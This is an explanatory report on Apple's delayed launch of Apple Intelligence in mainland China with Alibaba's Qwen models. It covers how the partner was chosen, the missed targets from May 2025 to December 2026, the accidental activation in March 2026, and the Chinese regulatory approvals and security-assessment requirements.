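# Alibaba's difficult path as Apple's AI partner in China, 2025–2026

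## What is the partnership between Apple and Alibaba, and who called it a rough ride?

Apple and Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, are partners in bringing Apple's generative AI features to iPhones in mainland China. At the start of December 2026, the public there still could not use them. Apple had announced on 31 October that the first features would arrive in December with iOS 27.3, an iPhone software update (Constantin, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*, 2026). Developers had been testing them since 4 November and received a third test version on 1 December (新浪网 [Sina], *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来*, 2026).

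### Apple Intelligence and its outside chatbot

Apple calls the whole set of features Apple Intelligence. It first came out in the United States in October 2024, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. The features are built into the phone's ordinary software instead of a single app. *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), a report from the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), lists the features in the Chinese test version. Writing Tools can rewrite, proofread or summarise text. Clean Up removes unwanted things from photographs, Genmoji makes new emoji, and Visual Intelligence identifies nearby objects and places. Live Translation works in messages, phone calls and, through some Apple earphones, face-to-face conversation. Apple Intelligence also summarises mail and notifications.

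Most of this runs on models that Apple built. Lighter work uses an on-device model, which runs on the phone instead of a remote server. Apple (2025) opened this model to outside developers in June 2025 for use in their own apps. Requests too heavy for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute, a system of Apple servers designed so that Apple cannot read or keep the data.

Apple added an optional chatbot from another company, which the website iDrop News describes as a fallback for anything Apple's own systems could not handle. In most countries it is OpenAI's ChatGPT. iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China* lists its main uses as writing new text in Writing Tools, making images in the Image Playground app, answering complicated questions put to Siri (Apple's voice assistant), and analysing pictures in Visual Intelligence. For example,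 Apple's models can shorten an email, but writing a letter from scratch may need ChatGPT.

Apple could not bring this arrangement to mainland China unchanged. The most obvious obstacle was that OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. Anthropic's Claude is also unavailable, according to an August 2026 Reuters report published in The Standard as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*. Replacing ChatGPT would not have been enough, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, must register a generative AI service before the public may use it, and its July 2026 registration was for Apple Intelligence itself. The CAC registered seven such services for smartphones at the time, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026). One of the others belonged to Huawei, a Chinese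 company, so the requirement did not apply only to foreign firms.

Accounts differ on what else the rules required of Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China* says Apple had to work with a local company. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, relaying a Bloomberg report of February 2025, says Apple had to use local models on devices bought in China. That stricter requirement is hard to reconcile with what Apple eventually prepared. By August 2026, according to the Reuters report, Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support, and Constantin writes that the Chinese features run on Apple's own models.

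Alibaba's AI fills the role in China that ChatGPT has elsewhere. Users can access it through Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, for example to ask about a photo, a PDF or a set of slides. Xinhua reports that users choose whether to switch it on and what to share with it, and that Alibaba has said it will not train its models on their requests or the answers. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported in August 2026 that an earlier Apple guide for Mac computers had similar terms, requiring users to activate the extension and sign in to an account with Alibaba's service.

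Some descriptions give Alibaba a much larger role. MacDailyNews reported in *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) that Alibaba's model powers nearly all the listed features, including photo editing and notification summaries. Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications cited by Xinhua, described it as the "primary system-level AI backbone" of Apple's devices in China. The companies' own announcements support the smaller role, and even Alibaba, which had good reason to claim more, named only the same three places in the software.

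The December release also leaves out Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant using Google's Gemini models that Apple presented in June 2026 (*WWDC26*, 2026). On a support page, Apple promises mainland China only a "core set" of features while it works through regulatory requirements. Chinese users are therefore mostly getting features that Americans began to receive two years earlier.

### Alibaba and Qwen

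Alibaba grew out of online shopping. Its founding team created the marketplace Taobao in co-founder Jack Ma's apartment, and the company later built a large cloud computing business. It then struggled through a long regulatory crackdown by Beijing and a slump in consumer spending after the pandemic, according to Fortune's *Alibaba shares surge to highest since 2022 on AI rally* (2025), a Bloomberg story. In 2023, two of Ma's longest-serving lieutenants took over, Joe Tsai as chairman and Eddie Wu as chief executive. They refocused on the core shopping business, cut cloud prices to win back customers, and decided to spend heavily on AI, including investments in start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu.

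The rest of the effort went into Qwen, Alibaba's own family of AI models, which can write text, create images, and analyse documents and photographs. Alibaba introduced the first Qwen model in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen, a few months after ChatGPT set off a race among Chinese technology companies. It soon began to publish the weights of many models, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that anyone could download, run and adapt them. This made Qwen popular well outside China. *Apple’s China AI partner has had a rough ride* (Lucia, 2026) cites a count by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, of more than 2 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, well ahead of Google's and Meta's models. Downloads are a loose measure, since one developer or automated system can account for many of them.

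Alibaba has a second family of models, Tongyi Wanxiang, for images and video. Both families appear in the permits that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave Apple in autumn 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

Qwen had only recently gained a good reputation when Apple was choosing a partner. In January 2025 Alibaba published its own test scores, in which Qwen 2.5 Max outperformed Meta's Llama and V3, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. By February, Bloomberg counted Alibaba among China's leading AI developers, along with Tencent, ByteDance and several start-ups.

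### How Apple chose its partner

The Information reported in February 2025 that Apple had first considered Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, as its main AI partner in 2024, but that Baidu's models had not met Apple's requirements. MacRumors relayed the report and also noted news from the same week that Apple had "passed over" DeepSeek, whose cheaply developed models had just caused a sharp fall in US stocks.

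The Apple news site AppleInsider reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was another candidate. The evidence for Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, is weaker. A digest accompanying Caixin's *Apple, Alibaba Join Forces to Bring AI to iPhones in China* (2025) lists Tencent as a rumoured candidate, along with ByteDance and Zhipu, but does not report that Apple tested Tencent's models. Caixin labels the digest as AI-generated and "for reference only".

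The Information reported that Apple was working with Alibaba on AI features for China and that both companies had already submitted material to the Chinese authorities for approval. Within days, early on 13 February 2025, Caixin confirmed the collaboration, citing three unnamed sources, but its sources did not make clear whether Apple would work with only one company. Later that day the Chinese outlet Yicai reported that Alibaba had confirmed the work, and Joe Tsai discussed it at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He said Apple had "talked to a number of companies in China" and "in the end they chose to do business with us", adding, "They want to use our AI to power their phones."

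Alibaba's shares rose as much as 9.2% that Thursday, to their highest level since 2022. They had already been climbing for a month on enthusiasm for Chinese AI in general.

Tsai's statement is the strongest evidence that Apple chose Alibaba, since he was Alibaba's chairman and spoke on the record. He gave no launch date or reason for Apple's decision, and his phrase about powering phones suggests a larger role than Qwen has in iOS 27.3. He may have been speaking loosely. The plan may also have changed, since Reuters reported in August 2026 that Apple at first leaned towards its Chinese partners' models and only later trained one of its own.

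The reasons in circulation for the choice are nearly all reasons against somebody else.

| Reported reason | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's models did not meet Apple's requirements | The Information, relayed by MacRumors | A news report; no named source at either company |
| Baidu kept its model team apart from its business team, which made cooperation harder | Caixin | AI-generated digest |
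| Tencent and ByteDance were in dispute with Apple over App Store commissions | Caixin | AI-generated digest |
| Zhipu lacked the size and experience for a client like Apple | Caixin | AI-generated digest |

Only the first of these reasons is stated directly in a news report. The dispute over commissions (the 30% that Apple takes from sales in apps) is a plausible motive, but it doesn't clearly distinguish the candidates, because the same digest mentions similar friction between Apple and Alibaba. Qwen's test scores and Alibaba's cloud business may have helped Alibaba, but these are guesses.

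Apple's sales in China help explain why it wanted a partner there. China is its second-largest iPhone market, according to Counterpoint Research's *With China in Apple’s AI Cart, Competition Set to Heat Up* (2026). In 2024 the Chinese brand Vivo overtook Apple as the country's top smartphone seller, and Apple's shipments there fell by 17%, according to figures from the research firm Canalys cited by MacRumors.

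Apple kept working with Baidu after picking Alibaba. In July 2026, representatives of both companies told the South China Morning Post that they were working with Apple on Apple Intelligence in China, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). Alibaba owns the newspaper, but this matters little for a statement from its own representative, and Alibaba had no obvious interest in obtaining a confirmation from its rival Baidu. Qwen is the only outside chatbot that Apple has announced for the December release. The public statements are much less clear about Baidu's share of the work.

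### The "rough ride"

The phrase comes from TechNode, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology. On 6 November 2026, two days after the Chinese test version came out, it published Lucia's article under the headline "Apple's China AI partner has had a rough ride". The headline refers to Qwen, rather than to the partnership or the long wait for the launch. In an editor's note at the top, TechNode describes the Apple deal as the high point of "an unusually fast ascent" made difficult by "internal skepticism, fierce competition and senior departures".

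Lucia writes that some teams inside Alibaba kept using Meta's Llama well into 2024, and that the company's travel service Fliggy and its wholesale site Alibaba.com later experimented with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's success put Qwen's developers under heavy pressure in early 2025. In March 2026 Qwen's technical leader, Junyang Lin, abruptly resigned, and the head of post-training (the later stage of a model's training) left too. Much of this was already known. Lucia relies on The Information for the doubts inside Alibaba and the pressure from DeepSeek, and on the Chinese business outlet 36Kr for the quarrels behind the departures. The article is a short history of the Qwen model family, and Apple appears at the end as the customer.

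Constantin used a phrase close to TechNode's, but about the launch itself: "The road here has been bumpy." The trouble began well before Qwen's leaders resigned. Apple and Alibaba missed an early target of May 2025, and the next month trade tensions between the United States and China held up the release, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025). In March 2026 the features appeared on some Chinese iPhones by mistake, and Apple withdrew them. Apple blamed a software glitch and said that the rollout depended on regulatory approval, the Shanghai outlet City News Service reported. The CAC's registration came in July, and the ministry's permits for individual phone models came in October. Meanwhile, officials in Washington objected to an American company putting Alibaba's AI on its phones.

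## How did a launch planned for May 2025 become one in December 2026?

On 31 October 2026, Apple gave its first public date for launching Apple Intelligence in mainland China. Earlier dates came from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people, or from Apple news sites that guessed from test software. Apple therefore broke no public promise when the features failed to appear in May 2025, at the end of that year or in spring 2026. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Apple missed its own internal plan in 2025. The evidence for the other dates before December 2026 is much weaker.

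### The first target: May 2025 at the earliest

On 14 February 2025, the day after news broke that Joe Tsai had confirmed the partnership, Bloomberg reported that Apple was working towards a Chinese launch by mid-2025, possibly in May. Li (2025), in *Apple Intelligence Could be Available in China in May*, relayed the report the next day. Apple had set up several teams in China and the United States for the launch, according to Engadget's *Apple could roll out AI features for iPhones in China*. May 2025 was the early end of a range, although later accounts often treat it as the planned date.

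*Apple Intelligence for China*, a later article on the German technology site heise, drew on Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's Apple reporter, and gave summer as the likely launch time. Apple had still not commented publicly on its AI for China, and heise noted that people had found Tsai's confirmation unusual.

A May 2025 launch would have come only five months after Apple's earlier arrangement with Baidu reportedly faltered in December 2024 over technical problems and disagreements about privacy (AppleInsider, 2026). Apple and Alibaba had reportedly submitted their material to the Chinese authorities by February 2025, which left about three months for approval. The CAC registered the service 17 months later.

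Some readers also expected the features to reach China in April 2025 because they mistook language support for a launch in the country. In February Apple said that Apple Intelligence would support more languages from April. Tim Cook, its chief executive at the time, later said that iOS 18.4 had brought the features to simplified Chinese, among other languages. AppleInsider (2025) described this as a promise to launch in China in April, but noted in the same article that "language support is not the same as country support". Simplified Chinese is the script of mainland China, but people in Singapore and elsewhere use it too, and Apple did not need the CAC's approval to serve them.

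Apple never announced the delay. Outsiders inferred it from test versions of iOS, which Apple gives to developers some weeks before a public release. By early May, Apple had issued four test versions of iOS 18.5 without turning on Apple Intelligence in China. On 5 May, Bloomberg's Apple newsletter suggested that the launch had moved to iOS 18.6, which meant June at the earliest.

On 16 June, Alibaba announced a version of its Qwen3 model for MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips. AppleInsider took this as a sign that the Chinese launch was close. It was weak evidence, since any developer can use MLX. The launch was still about 18 months away. Trade tensions reportedly held up the release that month. Around the same time, BGR still thought the features might come with iOS 18.6, then about a month away. In November, Chinese users still had no Apple Intelligence features.

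### The end of 2025 and the feedback form

The end of 2025 was more a possible launch date than a target. It comes mainly from a November MacRumors article, published after the United States and China had reached a trade truce. MacRumors reasoned that Apple might include the Chinese features in iOS 26.2, the last iPhone update of the year, if it had won approval. (Apple had jumped from iOS 18 to iOS 26 that autumn.) But the site had found no sign of the features in the test versions, and neither Apple nor Alibaba had given a date.

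MacRumors was hopeful because Apple had put up a web form for comments on Apple Intelligence, including its content, privacy and general functioning. The form accepted only phone numbers beginning with +86, the country code for mainland China, which suggested that Apple meant it for people living there rather than for Chinese speakers in general. Users could comment on features that were not officially available in China: Writing Tools, Clean Up, notification summaries, suggested replies and several kinds of summary in Mail, Messages, Safari and Notes.

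Apple then removed the form, and MacRumors noted this in its article without giving a reason. Apple may have published the page too early by mistake, or expected an approval that did not come. Either way, someone at Apple had already prepared to collect complaints from Chinese customers. Most of the features MacRumors listed were also in the version Apple announced a year later, so Apple seems to have mostly decided by November 2025 what it would offer. But the form was not evidence that the regulator had agreed, and 2025 ended without a launch.

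### The accidental activation of 30 March 2026

On 30 March 2026 some iPhone owners in mainland China found an entry for "Apple Intelligence & Siri" in the Settings app. Screenshots on social media showed a switch for Apple Intelligence at the top, with the same layout and general labels as in English-speaking countries. Users confirmed that they could use writing tools, photo editing and personalised emoji, according to eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn't Supposed to)* (2026). Apple withdrew the features after "a few hours".

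The release date is given in US time. When AppleInsider reported at 4:09 p.m. US Eastern time on 30 March that Apple lacked approval, it was just after 4 a.m. on 31 March in Beijing. Most Chinese iPhone owners were probably asleep for at least part of the country's first release of Apple Intelligence.

At first it was hard to tell whether the launch was real. In *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports*, Christoffel considered whether the release was an accident or a test, but decided it looked too widespread to be a mistake. He later updated the article to say it had been a mistake. AppleInsider was more cautious because it had found no press release and no mention of the features on the front page of Apple's Chinese App Store.

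Reports differ on which version of iOS the features required. Christoffel wrote that iOS 26.4 might be needed. L0vetodream, a well-known Apple leak account on social media, said the features had arrived during the installation of iOS 26.5, whose first developer beta had just come out. AppleInsider relied on this claim and concluded that Apple would not promote the features before the full public release of iOS 26.5. But Gurman wrote that the activation was unrelated to the iOS 26.5 beta.

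The reports of widespread access fit Gurman's account better, since only a small share of users would have installed a developer version on its first day. Apple also withdrew the features within hours. Most likely, the software was already on the phones and Apple turned it on from its servers, so people with either version could have seen it. L0vetodream may simply have noticed the features while installing an update. Apple has not published a technical account that would settle the question.

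The most important evidence about the schedule is Gurman's statement on X that Apple Intelligence had launched "in error", that it had been "ready to go for months" and that Apple did not yet have regulatory approval. He added that no launch was imminent. iphonewalle's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026), a copy of a MacRumors story, gives his reasons for calling the launch a mistake. He argued that Apple would not release AI features in China without an announcement or in the middle of the night there. The features also used Google's reverse image search, and China blocks Google.

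This last point is hard to reconcile with the claim that everything was ready, because a version ready for China should not have depended on a search service that Chinese users cannot reach. Apple may have turned on its international version by mistake while the Chinese one remained hidden. eWeek described the use of Google only as Apple's practice in other markets and said that Apple would have to change it for China. But L0vetodream believed that the phones were using a model from Baidu, which would suggest a Chinese version. Nobody seems to have published a test showing which company's systems answered users' requests.

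"Ready" may also have meant something narrower than it sounds. Apple had trained its own model for China by August 2026, but it is unclear how much of that work it had finished by March. Still, Gurman's statement is consistent with the feedback form from the previous November, and both suggest that Apple had a product it was prepared to release well before it had permission.

Apple had also run a legal risk. You Yunting, an intellectual property lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that even the brief release could have violated Chinese rules on AI security evaluations, algorithm filings and data protection. According to eWeek's account of his comments, the regulator could treat releasing the features in China before completing these steps as providing a service without meeting legal obligations, which could lead to administrative penalties. His argument applies however briefly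 the features were available and whether or not Apple meant to release them, though a regulator might consider both when deciding how severe to be.

Apple had made no official statement when eWeek published its article on 31 March. City News Service reported that a software glitch was the cause, which agrees with Gurman's account but doesn't explain how the glitch happened. Reports from those days discuss a possible penalty, not an actual one. Whatever the CAC thought of the incident, it registered Apple Intelligence three and a half months later.

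Apart from this accident, there is little evidence that spring 2026 was a target. AppleInsider inferred its suggestion of iOS 26.5 from a leaker's post, and Gurman contradicted it the same day.

### Approval in July, but no launch in September

On 15 July 2026 the CAC registered the service. MacRumors' headline, *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026), was slightly premature because Apple still needed permits for individual phones. The regulator gave no launch date (Quartz, 2026). Alibaba confirmed its role that day, and a spokesperson told CNBC that Qwen would be part of Apple Intelligence in China on iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

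The obvious next opportunity was iOS 27, Apple's main software release of the year. After Reuters reported on the new model in August, PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* called a launch with iOS 27 probable. This was a reasonable guess, because Apple had its registration and the update was only weeks away, but Apple had not promised to launch then.

iOS 27 reached Chinese users on 15 September without the features. 中华网's *苹果iOS 27正式版推送！iPhone 11也能升* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal China.com, reported that the update notes for mainland iPhones did not even mention Apple Intelligence and that the launch date remained unknown. The same release brought a new generation of Apple Intelligence to users elsewhere, and Siri AI to some of them, though not to iPhone owners in the European Union. Chinese users were still waiting for the features of 2024,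 so they had fallen further behind.

### December 2026

Permits covering recent iPhones followed on 29 September. On 14 October Bloomberg reported, citing people with knowledge of the plans, that Apple would launch in December with iOS 27.3. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *Apple's first AI features reach China in December, after a two-year wait*. Bloomberg had also reported the original May target, with the same kind of sourcing, but Apple now had the registration and permits for recent iPhones, both of which it had lacked in February 2025.

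Apple confirmed the date about two weeks later in a press release on its Chinese website. Accounts date the release to both 30 and 31 October because it was Friday afternoon in California and early Saturday in China. *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported the news that Saturday morning and put Alibaba's model first in its headline. Apple said the first developer test version would arrive on Wednesday 4 November, which MacRumors noted was probably 3 November in the United States.

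Apple's commitment was narrower than Alibaba's description in July. Apple promised a December launch only for the iPhone. 凤凰网 reported that other devices would follow once Apple had the necessary approvals, but Apple gave no date for iPads, Macs or the Vision Pro.

Apple released the test version on schedule. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) dated the release to 4 November, Beijing time, and MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) appeared on 3 November, US time. Unlike in March, developers in China could now turn on the features with Apple's permission.

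The third developer version came out in the United States on 30 November. *Apple Releases Third Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* (Levytam, 2026) reported that public testers, who volunteer to try unfinished updates, could install the same software a day later. This was still not a general release. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) described the software as close to the final version, which was due later in December.

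On 7 December Apple gave developers a release candidate of iOS 27.3, the version that it sends to everyone if testers find no serious problem. Blake (2026), in *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here*, wrote that the public release could come the following week. 凤凰网 (2026), in *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁*, made the same forecast based on Apple's usual release schedule. As of 8 December, iOS 27.3 had not reached the public. A serious fault could still delay the release by some days, but a slip into 2027 looks unlikely.

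### The length of the delay

| Expected launch | Who gave the date, and when | Apple's public position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, possibly May | Bloomberg, 14 February 2025 | No date | Still not launched on 16 June 2025 |
| iOS 18.6, summer 2025 | Bloomberg, 5 May 2025 | No date | No features in China by November 2025 |
| iOS 26.2, December 2025 | MacRumors, November 2025, as a possibility | No date | Apple still lacked approval in March 2026 |
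| iOS 26.5, spring 2026 | AppleInsider, 30 March 2026, from a leaker's post | No date | Gurman said that no launch was imminent |
| iOS 27, September 2026 | PhoneArena, August 2026, as a prediction | No date | iOS 27 came out on 15 September without the features |
| iOS 27.3, December 2026 | Bloomberg, 14 October 2026 | Confirmed on 31 October 2026 | Release candidate on 7 December; not public by 8 December |

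The delay from May 2025 to December 2026 is 19 months, or about 17 and a half months if counted from the middle of 2025, the later end of Bloomberg's original range.

Apple (2024) dated the American release to 28 October 2024. If iOS 27.3 comes out in the week of 14 December 2026, Chinese users will have waited about 25 and a half months since then. Some reports get these intervals slightly wrong. Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026) placed the start of developer testing "almost two years" after the American launch, but the gap was two years and a week. Constantin put the CAC's registration about 22 months after the launch elsewhere, but it came about 20 and a half months after 28 October 2024.

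Most of the delay came before the registration on 15 July 2026, thirteen and a half months after the end of May 2025. Ten of those months passed before the accidental activation. Another five months will pass between the registration and a mid-December launch, of which developer testing, from 4 November to the release candidate, takes up only about five weeks.

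## Which Chinese approvals were needed, and why did they take so long?

Apple needed two kinds of approval before it could turn on Apple Intelligence for iPhone owners in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had to register the service, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had to issue new network access permits for the phones. Apple got the registration on 8 July 2026 and the permits on 29 September. The requirements are largely public, but the CAC has not said why the registration took so long. The usual explanations come from unnamed sources or are inferred from the order of events.

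### The 2023 rules

The registration requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC, MIIT and five other government bodies issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 解 and 赵 (2023) noted that the government had gone from draft to final text in only three months.

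Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning those that could influence what people think or get them to act together. Providers must carry out a security assessment, file details of their algorithms with the regulator, and update the filing if those details change. The algorithm filing is older than the Interim Measures. China introduced it for recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and extended it to AI-made text, images and voices in January 2023, according to a Han Kun overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

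Apple had reason to know these rules well. On 31 July 2023, almost a year before Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, telling developers that they lacked the licences needed in China. 解 and 赵 do not name the operator, but news reports at the time identified it as Apple.

A company applies through the cyberspace office of the province or city where it is based. The procedure is called *bei'an*, which English reports translate as either "filing" or "registration". A lighter procedure covers apps that only connect to a model the CAC has already registered. In January and February 2026, 48 services completed the full procedure and 46 apps or functions completed the lighter one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. An app that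 only passed questions to Qwen might have qualified for the lighter procedure. Apple wanted to offer a service under its own name, with a model on the phone, and went through the full procedure.

The CAC was also punishing companies that skipped these steps. In April 2026, shortly after Apple Intelligence was accidentally activated in China, it began a campaign against AI abuses, including failure to register models. By early July it had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest that the law firm 植德律师事务所 produces partly with AI.

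### The security assessment

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, sets the performance thresholds for models that the Interim Measures leave out. A national standard based on the same scheme, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, while Apple was still waiting for approval.

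The 2024 document lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement against the state, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and privacy violations. It calls for providers to build three banks of test questions and draw random samples from them. One bank tests whether the model's answers are acceptable across all these risks. Another contains questions the model should refuse. The third contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive subject.

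| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

With the minimum sample sizes, a model needs at least 900 acceptable answers in the general test. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones.

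Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 93% of the general test questions and refuses 96% of the forbidden ones, but also refuses 7% of the permitted ones. It passes the first two tests and fails the third. Its developer might then loosen the filter. If the model now refuses only 4% of permitted questions but also only 94% of forbidden ones, it fails again, because it must refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions. The developer has to get the model to distinguish the two kinds of question better, which is harder than making it more or less cautious overall.

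Apple's service probably went through these tests or similar ones, because Apple needed a security assessment under Article 17 and this was the standard method. This has not been publicly confirmed, and neither Apple nor the CAC has published test scores, the number of attempts or any adjustments for a model that runs on a phone. The Next Web's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence* attributes a delay of more than a year to content filtering requirements and the security evaluation. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence that Apple ever failed a test.

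### The registration of July 2026

The law firm's digest, citing the CAC's announcement of 15 July 2026, lists the seven registered smartphone services as Apple Intelligence, Huawei's Xiaoyi AI, OPPO's Andes GPT, Vivo's BlueLM on-device model, Xiaomi's HyperAI, Samsung's Galaxy AI and the Nubia Doubao phone model. Nubia is a phone brand of the Chinese company ZTE, so some reports name ZTE instead. Doubao is ByteDance's AI brand.

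The CAC cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones for the first time, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Most earlier registrations were for services that run on remote servers.

The announcement came a week after the clearance itself. Apple's service passed on 8 July, and the applicant was Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), according to Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026). All seven companies received their registration numbers that day, as 新浪网's *国行苹果AI功能完成备案,合作方包括巴巴* (2026) reported. (The article wrongly credits MIIT with publishing the list.)

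The registration at first covered only iPhones, not the other devices that Alibaba had named in its July statement. On 9 November the Shanghai cyberspace office announced that it now included Apple's tablets and laptops, according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). The announcement mentioned neither desktop Macs nor the Vision Pro, so the headline of MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence clears China regulatory hurdle for iPads and Macs* (2026) is slightly too broad.

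### Why Apple could not launch in July

The CAC's decision covered the AI service. Apple also needed MIIT, which licenses phones that connect to China's public networks, to update its iPhone permits. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* therefore calls the July decision only an "initial clearance".

MIIT published the updated records on 14 October, including one for the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, sold in China as model A3721. In *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, the China Daily reporter Ma Si (2026) wrote that Apple had renewed its permit on 29 September and that the new version included registration numbers for the AI models on the phone.

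The South China Morning Post reported the same day that the new permits also covered the iPhone 18 Pro and several older iPhones. The permits named Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba model families, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, according to a summary in InternetUA's *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в iPhone* (2026). The reports do not mention a Baidu model in the permits, although TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) says Apple was working with Baidu on search and Siri-related functions.

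The Qwen registration number ends in 20230901, apparently a date in September 2023, the month Alibaba opened Qwen to the Chinese public. So when Ma describes the three models as "newly filed", this can only mean that Apple had newly added them to the phone's permit.

| Date | Authority | What it cleared | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2026, announced 15 July | CAC | Apple Intelligence as a public service | iPhones |
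| 29 September 2026, published 14 October | MIIT | Phones carrying Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang | iPhone Duo, iPhone 18 Pro and several older iPhones |
| Announced 9 November 2026 | Shanghai cyberspace office | Apple Intelligence as a public service | iPads and Mac laptops |

The permits came 83 days after the registration. That delay explains why Apple could not include the features in the first release of iOS 27 in mid-September, but not why it waited until December. Apple started developer testing five weeks after receiving the permits, and may have needed time to finish the software.

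Wallstreetcn attributes the gap after July to the Chinese version's continued dependence on Google's image search. But that concern came from reports of the accidental release in March, which the article wrongly dates to the day of the CAC's announcement, so it is weak evidence of what was still unfinished in July.

Even after the two clearances, Apple needs the Chinese government's approval for later updates to the AI models, according to the MacRumors story republished by ChinaTechNews.com. Future features could therefore take longer to reach China too, though nobody yet knows how long a routine update will take.

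### Was the trade war to blame?

The Financial Times published the best-known explanation in early June 2025. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it reported that the CAC had stalled applications from Apple and Alibaba because of growing uncertainty in US-China relations. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since President Donald Trump had sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April and Apple's earliest planned launch date, in May, had just passed.

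Beijing also had an obvious motive to hold up Apple's application, since Apple is one of the best-known American companies in China and a delay would have done the Chinese government little harm. But that doesn't show that officials acted on the motive, and the CAC has never confirmed the report. The two people may have known that the application had stalled and guessed why.

The trade war probably does not explain the whole delay. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce on 30 October 2025, but the CAC did not register Apple's service until 8 July 2026, more than eight months later. Officials may have wanted to see whether the truce would last, or they may have restarted a review that took many months by itself.

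The trade war also doesn't easily explain why the CAC cleared Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, Vivo and Nubia on the same day as Apple, since it gave Beijing no reason to hold up its own phone makers. The CAC could have kept the whole group waiting because of Apple, but that seems unlikely.

The permit records list Apple's service under the registration number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, whose digits appear to begin with the date 16 June 2025. Clearance came more than a year later, so this may be the day the Shanghai office formally accepted the application, but no official explanation of the number has appeared.

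If so, the formal review took 387 days, and the papers that Apple and Alibaba had reportedly submitted by February 2025 were an earlier or less formal version. The Shanghai office would also have accepted the application less than two weeks after the Financial Times reported that it had stalled. The report could still be right, because officials can accept an application and then leave it untouched, but the process would not have stopped completely.

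### Other possible causes

China kept registering new AI services while Apple waited, so a general freeze does not explain the delay. The country had registered 346 generative AI services by 31 March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By December, the total was above 700, according to the headline of China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*. If the two counts are comparable, the authorities cleared around 40 a month over that period. The Shanghai office, which handled Apple's application, had 171 registered services by mid-July 2026, so it had plenty of experience with ordinary services.

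Apple's service was unusual because part of it runs on the phone. When a chatbot runs on a remote server, the provider can change the model or block a subject for everyone at once. A model stored on millions of phones can answer without contacting a server, and a correction may have to wait until users install an update. The CAC therefore had good reason to work out its approach before approving any company.

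The CAC had never cleared a phone-specific service before it cleared seven at once. The best explanation for the registration date seems to be that the regulator settled its approach to the whole category and then approved the first group together. This doesn't explain why the process took until July 2026, which politics may also have influenced.

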